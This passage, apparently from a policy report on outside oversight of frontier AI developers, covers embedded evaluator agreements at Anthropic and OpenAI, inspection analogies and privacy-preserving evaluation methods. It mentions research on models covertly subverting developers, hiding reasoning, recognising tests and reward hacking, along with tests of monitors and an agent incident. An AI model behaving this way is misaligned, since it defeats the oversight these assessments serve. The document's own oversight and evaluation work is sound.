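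The parties found it harder to agree on publication than on desks and laptops. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open during them. In proposals published on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let assessors disclose redactions and limits on their access.

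Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged information. Anthropic also withholds model architecture because the evaluators may work with other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

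Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the purpose is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. The public may still understand less than the company does. Zvi reports that in METR's November review of AI's effect on Anthropic's research speed, the company redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Readers knew METR had seen this evidence but couldn't assess it themselves.

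Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. Written criteria for moving up a tier would be better than a promise to consider it, because an assessor could then judge whether the lowest tier was worth its time.

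Anthropic's other large partner, the consulting firm Accenture, raises a different concern because Anthropic will pay it directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, though Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The letter does not rule out fees, but an investment of this size gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

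METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. Refusing fees does not remove such ties, and the field is so small that almost every qualified assessor will have former colleagues or friends at the company it examines.

### OpenAI's four agreements

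OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. It said the assessors would have access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. According to ITPro, the agreements also support OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | Subject | Access to unreleased models | A notable limit |
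|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints | Conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, unless it is told first |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models, under a promise of "deep access" | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
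| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from that run | The first phase covers only this run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | At least one internal-only model | No published results about internal-only models |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, more than thirty times the work in METR's pilot at Anthropic. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims they will assess: that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. These claims form a small safety case. The last matters most because,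 if a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use may only mean that nobody noticed its attempts.

Apollo can talk to OpenAI's employees, but an unusual rule limits how it can use what they say. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a decent reason for the rule, since people misremember and rumours are poor evidence. But a reader who learns only that OpenAI refused an attestation can't tell whether the matter was trivial or serious.

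OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo can speak to, though it says assessors can ask to speak to others. NPR reported that if an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The employees with the most to say about a safety failure may well be the least willing to discuss it on those terms. METR's proposal for private interviews would remove this obstacle.

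METR's agreement with OpenAI covers two assessments. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single run of reinforcement learning, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can sample checkpoints and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within the agreed access and resources. The second would test OpenAI's monitors, but the parties have only a preliminary agreement on it. In October METR had published a much broader proposal for assessing alignment, which described how to work out the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. Under the proposal, assessors would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than this proposal, as Mother Jones noticed.

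Goodfire's work may be useful without being much of an assessment. The company will analyse the inner workings of models during training so that OpenAI's researchers can fix problems, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a customer choosing an AI supplier should still give more weight to an assessor whose first duty is to report publicly.

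### Transluce's terms in detail

Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI starting in early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will examine OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which it runs after the main stage of training to detect problems such as deception and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring).

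The subject is well chosen, because OpenAI itself doubts how far such tests can be trusted. Its *How we measure alignment* calls them proxies and warns that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. One might expect the opposite, so even the direction of the error seems hard to guess. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in practice. An outsider could usefully check whether this also holds for deception.

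Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and can run some of its own tests on them. It can also read selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. It can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This reporting requirement is the best term in the agreement, because it lets OpenAI protect its secrets but not hide its refusals. Even a short pilot should therefore reveal something about how willing OpenAI is to give more access.

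Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, which will cover only the computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Critics dislike this power, which has a respectable precedent in nuclear inspections. Countries must consent to the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets. Unlike OpenAI, which chose Transluce, those countries cannot choose a different agency.

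If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly if the usual route fails. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

The public will receive less information. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so OpenAI can ask for far more to be removed than Anthropic can under the narrow categories in its agreement with METR. Transluce can state whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which should discourage the worst uses of this power.

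The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch deception reliably in released models but miss it in a newer internal one. Transluce could publish only the good result, and only the committee would learn about the bad one. OpenAI has a commercial reason for the ban, since such results would show rivals what it is about to release. But internal models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and they are the models customers can learn least about by other means. A hospital could learn something about the product it buys from a report limited to released models, but the rest of the public would get little reassurance about the models OpenAI runs internally.

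Transluce calls the pilot a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to assess the same evaluations more completely in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Six weeks from early December is mid-January, which leaves little time to write up the lessons before negotiating the next round.

### Seven questions every agreement has to answer

In their September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table compares their recommendations with the arrangements made so far.

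| Question | Recommendation | Closest match | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and model alignment | METR tested monitoring at Anthropic; OpenAI's agreements cover alignment and monitoring | None of OpenAI's four agreements centres on the restrictions |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, on a par with employees doing similar work | METR's team at Anthropic | Transluce sees selected material; Apollo speaks mainly to approved staff |
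| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with targeted investigations after incidents or major changes | METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident | They started only after the harm was done |
| On what terms? | Agreed beforehand, with reasons for any refusal of access | Transluce can publish OpenAI's refusals | OpenAI decides every request |
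| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redactions | METR can publish without Anthropic's approval | Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Where do they take serious concerns? | To a responsible senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government | Transluce can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Transluce's published route ends there |

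The paper's case for continuous assessment is that developers change their systems quickly. They release new models internally, give agents new tools and adjust the monitoring, so a finding from March may be wrong by June. A fixed visit is easier to plan and may be easier for a developer to accept, but assessors have to guess its length before they understand the systems. METR and Redwood guessed two days and needed six. A compromise is to continue until the assessors have completed an agreed list of tests, with a time limit to protect the developer.

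Visits at the developer's discretion are the easiest to arrange, so they are a natural starting point. But they let a developer invite assessors when it expects good results. Fixed dates prevent this but give staff time to tidy up beforehand. Unannounced visits, which food and nuclear inspectors use, would give assessors a better view of normal conditions. They would be awkward to arrange in AI, because assessors need vetting and laptops, and the developer might have to pause a training run. Assessors who are always present largely avoid these problems.

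Of the shortfalls in the table, the lack of a route to government matters less for now than the limits on access, since an assessor first has to find something worth reporting. The lack of embedded assessments of restrictions on agents matters more. Restrictions determine what an agent can do, while monitoring shows what it has done, often after the event. Weak restrictions contributed to several incidents in 2026, yet when the paper appeared, its authors knew of no embedded assessment of them. Developers have an understandable reason to delay such assessments, because a description of how they confine their agents would also help an attacker. But a future standard would have less to draw on for these restrictions than for any other subject.

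The recommendations may also require more than assessors can deliver. If five developers each hosted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 30 people who understand frontier systems, accept restrictions on their later careers and do not work for a developer. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says the organisation has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The paper acknowledges this shortage and suggests periodic visits of flexible length in the meantime, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes. Such visits are a more realistic target for most developers for 2027.

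The paper also proposes that each developer respond to the findings by publishing a plan that states which recommendations it accepts, and then reporting its progress. This requires few resources and no extra access, so developers could start with the reports from the current pilots.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Critics quickly compared the November agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She considered these conversations important because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they investigated. According to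 Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and that these were chosen because they are important to key safety claims. On this view, an assessor studying one training run does not need to read the whole company's messages.

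Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. There is little doubt about this, since Transluce has good reason to describe OpenAI's offer favourably. So under at least one of the four agreements, OpenAI has not yet given the access Altman promised. It could still keep the promise, and a pilot that leads to employee-like access would be a sensible way to do so. Mowshowitz hopes for this, but is worried because OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House accord and not the stronger pledge. He also gives the company credit for choosing credible assessors when nobody forced it to.

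The difference between OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's has more to do with familiarity than with the lack of standards OpenAI cites. Anthropic had no standard either when it gave METR's team access close to that of its own staff a month earlier, but METR had spent a year reviewing Anthropic's reports, and one METR employee had already worked on Anthropic's systems. OpenAI could justify cautious terms for an assessor it hardly knows, but less easily for METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI and recently tested OpenAI's monitors.

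Anthropic also compares too favorably with OpenAI if we look only at METR. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, whereas Transluce controls its own report at OpenAI, apart from the redactions and the ban on results about internal models. Each company gives different assessors different rights. The main difference is that one assessor at Anthropic has reached the level both chief executives promised, and no assessor at OpenAI clearly has.

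### Resident inspectors in other industries

Several industries have outside inspectors permanently on site. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, keeps examiners continuously at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Slaughterhouses cannot process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. Anthropic compares its own arrangement to the one at banks, arguing that a large bank knows its risks better than any outsider. Clubic notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect.

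The most important difference between bank examiners and assessors embedded at AI developers is the source of their authority. The law gives bank examiners their powers, so a bank cannot send them away, withhold a file because it is commercially sensitive, or replace them with a firm it prefers. An embedded assessor has only a contract, and usually hopes to get another. Developers can end a voluntary programme just when it becomes most useful, for example when the assessors start asking about a model that the company needs to release. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet been tested in this way.

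Inspectors who stay for years can also become too close to the people they inspect. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who are not embedded should periodically review the findings. Anthropic's agreement makes this harder because METR researchers outside the embedded team, even those who deal with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also makes it harder for the team's closest colleagues to tell it when it has become too trusting. METR could address this by rotating people through the team and having each newcomer review earlier conclusions under the same confidentiality rules.

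In the United States, certain senior bank examiners cannot take paid work from an institution they examined until a year after they leave their agency. The public needs a similar rule for AI assessors, since an assessor who hopes for a job at the developer may write a gentler report. A developer worried about its secrets would also want assessors barred from joining its rivals for a time. A standard contract could contain both rules, but they would make hiring harder for assessment organizations, which already have trouble recruiting.

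### What a later standard can take from the pilots

The pilots are already producing material for a standard, though perhaps more about how to conduct an assessment than about safety. Lawyers for developers and assessors have negotiated clauses on redaction, refused requests, staff approval and escalation that later parties can copy. Transluce will describe the conditions it worked under using AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum conditions for evaluations. If Apollo and METR did the same, readers could compare three assessments at one company despite their different terms.

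Some clauses have also been tested in practice. The visits to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident showed that an agreement should include a right to extend the work, because the researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit. OpenAI agreed to the extra days, but another developer might have refused. Apollo's attestation rule and Transluce's right to publish refusals will first be tested in the reports from the current pilots. If OpenAI refuses many attestations, later assessors will know to negotiate a different rule.

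The pilots also show what assessments cost. The AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face incident alone used about $400,000 in credits, within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire assessment at their lowest level of assurance. An incident involving hundreds of agents is unusual, and developers could provide the credits for less than the list price. But agents leave enormous records, and a standard that requires assessors to examine them will have to specify who pays for the computing.

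A pilot's findings sometimes suggest a specific requirement. Since about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, a first standard could require developers to keep complete records of what their internal agents do. Writing that rule doesn't require agreement on a safe level of risk, and an assessor can check compliance by comparing the records with a separate log of the agents' sessions. Complete records would also make every later assessment easier.

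To set thresholds, a committee needs similar measurements from several developers so that it can judge whether a result is good. If METR measures how often one developer's monitor catches misbehaviour, the committee learns only what one company achieved with one system, and the figure may be out of date before the committee meets. This is a reason to repeat the same few tests at different companies, even if each assessor would prefer to design its own.

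The weakest part of the staged approach is the move from one stage to the next. Transluce and OpenAI have said they intend to go further in 2027, but OpenAI can postpone that or offer the same access under a new name. The pilot agreement could have listed what Transluce would gain if it protected OpenAI's secrets and met its deadlines, such as access to employees without prior approval and the right to publish results about internal models after a delay. OpenAI might have refused, but Transluce would then have known before the six weeks began that OpenAI would not commit to these steps in advance. The next developer to sign a pilot could agree to such a schedule without waiting for a standard.

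## Assessing a system without exchanging secrets

Embedded assessors learn some of a developer's secrets, and their contracts mostly control what they can do with that knowledge. Remote execution, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are technical methods for answering a question about a system without handing over those secrets. Some of them also protect the assessor's own secrets.

### What each side has to hide

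A developer guards its weights and also its training data, which rivals could learn from. Assessors keep test questions private because a model that has trained on them can score well by remembering the answers. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has more than 24,000 prompts per language for its AILuminate safety benchmark. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it releases 12,000 for practice and keeps 12,000 private for the official test. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon reveals which steps are difficult, so a government may not want to send it to a company.

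Test questions can leak into training data without anybody cheating. For example, an assessor may send them through the developer's normal interface, where a server records them, and months later somebody may add the records to a training set. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of about half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to keep the prompts, but the assessor cannot check whether they have deleted them.

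The assessor could keep its benchmark secret by running the model on its own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer handed over a frontier model's weights for this purpose. In practice, the assessor has risked exposing the benchmark. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are particularly poor at protecting the assessor's privacy.

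### Remote execution

In remote execution, the assessor writes a program, the developer runs it on its own data, and the assessor receives only the result. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops free software called PySyft for this purpose, first tried the method with social media companies. The trials were part of the work of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and companies formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand to combat extremist content.

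*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial in which outside researchers tested whether the algorithm of Dailymotion, a French video platform, favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion put data on its videos, and on how strongly the algorithm recommended each one, on a secure server. It gave the researchers invented data in the same format so that they could write and test their program. The researchers then submitted the program with an explanation of what they wanted to find out, and Dailymotion reviewed both before letting the program run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, and they never saw the real data.

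A result can still reveal something about the people in the data, so the trials used differential privacy, which adds random noise to an answer to hide any one person's contribution. In a common version for counts, the average error is 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, the count is wrong by about 10 on average. That hardly matters in a dataset like LinkedIn's, which had about 70 million rows according to OpenDP, the project behind the privacy software. But if an assessor asks how many times a developer's agents tried to use a stolen password, and the true answer is six, this noise would make the answer useless. An assessor looking for rare failures should therefore agree beforehand which data needs this protection.

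Remote execution protects the developer much better than the assessor. The developer reads the assessor's program, so it learns what the assessor wants to know, and in OpenMined's early deployments it could refuse any question. The assessor has to trust that the server holds the real records and that nobody has removed unfavorable ones. Beers and Toner mention possible future checks for deleted records and for models swapped after an audit.

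The method requires little extra computing because the program runs much as it would for an employee. The main burden is the time people spend reviewing the program, although Dailymotion avoided a lengthy legal review because the researchers never saw its data. Model size does not limit the method, since the model stays where it is. But the trials examined records from recommendation systems, and a frontier developer's records of its internal agents would be far more sensitive and harder to imitate with invented data.

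### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company operating the machine should be unable to read it. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a statement of the software it has loaded. The statement includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. If the software is public, each side can build its own copy, calculate the hash, and send its secrets to the enclave only if that hash matches the one in the statement.

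For a double-blind evaluation, the developer or the assessor rents a machine with an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch the machine off but has no other privileges. After both have checked the fingerprint, the developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the assessor uploads its questions and scoring code. Each must approve the other's code. The enclave then runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

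Approving the code is awkward because it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. The assessor then knows that the hidden code cannot copy the questions elsewhere, even without knowing what it calculates.

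OpenMined tried a simpler version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They used public stand-ins for the secrets: GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time to transfer the files, run the test and return the result.

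Beers and Toner concluded from such trials that developers could no longer refuse access simply by citing privacy, security or intellectual property. That conclusion was premature in early 2025, because the material protected in the enclave trial was not actually secret.

The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which announced the tests in August, reports that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google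 could not see the prompts.

The second half of that claim depends on trusting Google. An enclave's protection relies on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together against the user, but here the cloud company was also the developer. Google's own services signed and verified the statement about the software. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of the operating system. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or restrict it to the approved list. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing this. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or OpenMined, disclose all of these gaps.

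Enclaves can also have security flaws. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker has to attach the equipment to the machine's memory, which a developer can do if it hosts the test in its own data centre. The 2026 pilot therefore protected prompts well against leaking into training by accident, but less well against a developer determined to read them. Preventing accidents may be enough for an ordinary benchmark, but a government whose test includes questions about biological weapons should probably insist on a machine that the developer does not control.

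Trask and colleagues put the extra computing required at less than 5 per cent. They took this figure from Nvidia, which makes the processor, rather than from the pilot. As in 2024, they found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing.

Scale is a more serious problem. The pilot used a single Nvidia processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each, a common format. In that format, a model with a trillion weights would need 25 such processors just to store it, so testing the largest models will require many enclaves working together. Trask and colleagues plan to try this next, but Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned after the earlier trial that the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of the model.

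In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, agreed with OpenMined to research confidential evaluations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could use one to prove that a reported test result came from a particular model. The developer first publishes a commitment, c = H(W, r), where H produces a fingerprint, W is the model's weights and r is a random number that helps to keep them hidden. It can't change the weights later without changing the fingerprint. The assessor then supplies an input x, and the developer returns the model's output y with a proof that it knows some W and r for which c = H(W, r) and y = f(W,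 x), where f is the published calculation that the model performs. The assessor can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The assessor has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but it doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or cloud company. The same approach can cover training data. For example, a developer that has committed to a dataset could prove that certain documents are not in it, but it would also have to prove that it trained the model only on that dataset.

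In this basic form, the method does not hide the questions from the developer, who needs them to run the model. If the assessor sends them only after the developer has committed to the weights, the developer cannot have trained that model on them. But the developer could train its next model on them, so each set works only once, even if the assessor spent months writing it. Revealing the questions to the developer also makes the method unsuitable for hazardous ones.

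Proving a calculation also takes far more computing than running it. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a calculation by a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If each of AILuminate's 12,000 private prompts needed a 15-minute proof, one machine would take 125 days. Frontier models are much larger. Charnock and colleagues expect that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs will both have to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale.

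Proofs could be practical sooner for spot checks. Suppose a developer passes an assessment with one model and then secretly uses a cheaper one for 5 per cent of its customers' requests. The assessor picks 60 past answers at random and asks for proof that the committed model produced each one. The chance that at least one came from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 15 hours. The developer would have to commit to a record of every answer before it knew which ones the assessor would pick. It would also have to save any random numbers the model used.

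### The RUSI taskforce

Developers and assessors also need to decide when such protection is worth the effort. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce on this question with support from Google. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including assessors, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers. Rumman Chowdhury took part, as did George Balston of AVERI and Pegah Maham of Google, who later worked on the double-blind pilot. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert published the results in May 2026 in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

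The main proposal is a matrix that compares seven types of access with the security risks each could create, such as theft of the model or access that continues after an assessment ends. The matrix rates most combinations as low, medium or high risk. For example, permission to read the model's internals carries a high risk of theft, while ordinary queries carry a medium risk because someone could use the answers to train an imitation. Permission to change the model is the riskiest type overall. Stolen passwords and accounts that nobody closes make every type of access riskier.

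For each risk, the report suggests technical, procedural and contractual precautions. It recommends enclaves to protect against theft and accidental exposure, as well as simpler measures, such as accounts that expire automatically and a check of the assessor's security before it receives access. The developer is responsible for the technical precautions and shares responsibility for most of the others with the assessor.

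The report recommends that developers, assessors and policymakers agree on common names for access levels, and suggests AL1 to AL3 as a starting point. It also calls for shared rules for granting, securing, monitoring and withdrawing access, and for the parties to share information about security incidents and update the matrix as evidence accumulates.

The matrix could make negotiations more specific. If a developer refuses access to log-probabilities, an assessor could ask which risk it has in mind and why the suggested precautions would not be enough. But the ratings are experts' judgements, and the report acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of its examples come from external assessments. The closest is Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared on a public file-sharing network in 2023 after Meta gave it to approved researchers. The report does not try to define "sufficient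 access", so it cannot settle how much an assessor should get. Its risk categories also cover only the developer's secrets, not the risk that a developer will train on an assessor's questions.

### Finding out what to ask

All of these technical methods require the assessor to know its question in advance. The assessor has to write a program, a set of prompts or a calculation, which the developer usually has to approve. In an early assessment, the assessor often doesn't yet know what to ask.

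In the earlier example of a developer's monitor, the assessor found the 1,200 missing sessions by asking for a list from a different system. If the assessor had used remote execution to analyse only the monitor's own records, it would have found nothing wrong. Invented data supplied by a developer has the same weakness, since it includes only the records the developer thought to imitate. An enclave would not help either, because it would run the test as written even if the test was the wrong one.

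The best method depends on what the assessor wants to know.

| Question | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model answer a secret set of questions about pathogens? | Enclave | The developer should not see the questions |
| How often did internal agents trigger a security alert last month? | Remote execution | The records can stay with the developer |
| Did the assessed model produce the answers customers received? | Zero-knowledge proof | A small random sample is enough |
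| Which agents does the monitor miss? | Work on site | The answer may be in a system the assessor has not heard of |

An assessor on site can follow up a surprising answer within minutes by asking an engineer or opening another file. With the technical methods, each new question needs another round of approval. If 40 follow-up questions each took the 27 minutes of discussion and preparation that the 2024 trial needed, the parties would spend 18 hours on calls. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves also required everyone to be online at the same time. A developer that can refuse each question learns what the assessor is starting to suspect.

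On-site work protects secrets much less well than technical methods do, so it makes sense to have people on site work out which questions to ask and then use technical methods to repeat them. An assessor could turn findings like METR's at Anthropic into a fixed set of staged attacks and run them in an enclave against other developers' monitors, without those developers seeing the attacks or the assessor seeing the monitors. This would also provide the comparable measurements that a committee needs to set a threshold. The developer that hosted the on-site work would have to let the assessor reuse what it learned, probably after the weaknesses had been fixed, and they should negotiate that permission before the assessor arrives.

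## Bringing developers, assessors and insurers together to write a first standard

Several developers must agree to take the same tests for their measurements to be comparable. A convenor gets the parties to agree on one set of terms, and can be a nonprofit, an industry association, an insurer or a government agency.

### What a convenor can do

A convenor can pool test results without naming companies. Suppose five developers let an assessor stage the same 200 attempts to misuse a password, and their monitors catch 94, 91, 88, 80 and 62 per cent of them. The developer at 88 per cent cannot tell from its own result how it compares with the others, and the one at 62 per cent is unlikely to publish its figure. From the pooled figures, a committee can see that three of the five would fail a threshold of 90 per cent, while only one would fail a threshold of 75 per cent. The committee still has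 to decide what detection rate is high enough, but it knows what rates companies can achieve.

Anonymity is hard to keep with so few companies. Even if the convenor published only the average, 83 per cent, four developers that shared their scores with each other could work out the fifth one's score. Publishing results in broad bands would reveal less.

Somebody also has to settle the vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum calls an assessor's check of a developer's own tests "confirmation", while Brundage and colleagues call much the same thing "verification". The RUSI taskforce wanted common names for levels of access for similar reasons. Without them, two developers can sign agreements that sound alike but grant very different access.

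Pilots under one protocol are harder to arrange fairly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in the three joint testing exercises that governments' AI safety institutes have published, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document records them running a model. The paper separates authority over content, such as tasks and languages, from authority over the framework, which includes what counts as harm and how to score it. A convenor of developers and assessors could easily repeat this division by having assessors contribute questions while developers run and score the tests, which would give assessors less influence than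 the list of participants suggests.

The convenor can then publish a first version with a fixed revision date. Early norms tend to persist, and a revision date at least forces the parties to reconsider them. It also makes a mistake in the first version less embarrassing for assessors, so they may be willing to commit sooner.

A convenor can also collect conditional promises. In the game at the start, a developer lost 3 if it gave access alone. If it promises access only if the assessors commit to criteria, it gains 4 when they do and loses nothing when they don't, so it should sign however unlikely it thinks they are to commit. This removes the risk of moving first, though the other side can still leak secrets or narrow the terms later.

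Conditional promises can help even when a developer would rather wait and benefit from its rivals' disclosures. If an agreement takes effect only when all five developers sign, a developer that holds out sees no disclosures, but any one developer can block the agreement. If three signatures are enough, no single developer can block it, but each is again tempted to wait while others disclose.

### AEF-1, a standard for assessors

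The AI Evaluator Forum has gone furthest in writing shared terms for assessments of frontier models. It has twelve member organisations, including AVERI and SecureBio, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs it, according to NPR. Its first standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025. Stosz and staff from METR, AVERI and SecureBio helped write it, so assessors largely wrote the rules for their own work. AEF-1 groups its "minimum operating conditions" under five headings.

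| Heading | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | At least open-ended queries, and ideally access to the model's internals; enough computing power for exploratory tests; enough time |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the assessor; the assessor discloses potential conflicts |
| Analytic autonomy | The assessor decides the scope and methods, and how to interpret and present the results |
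| Transparency | The assessor describes its methods, results and access in enough detail for readers to interpret the findings |
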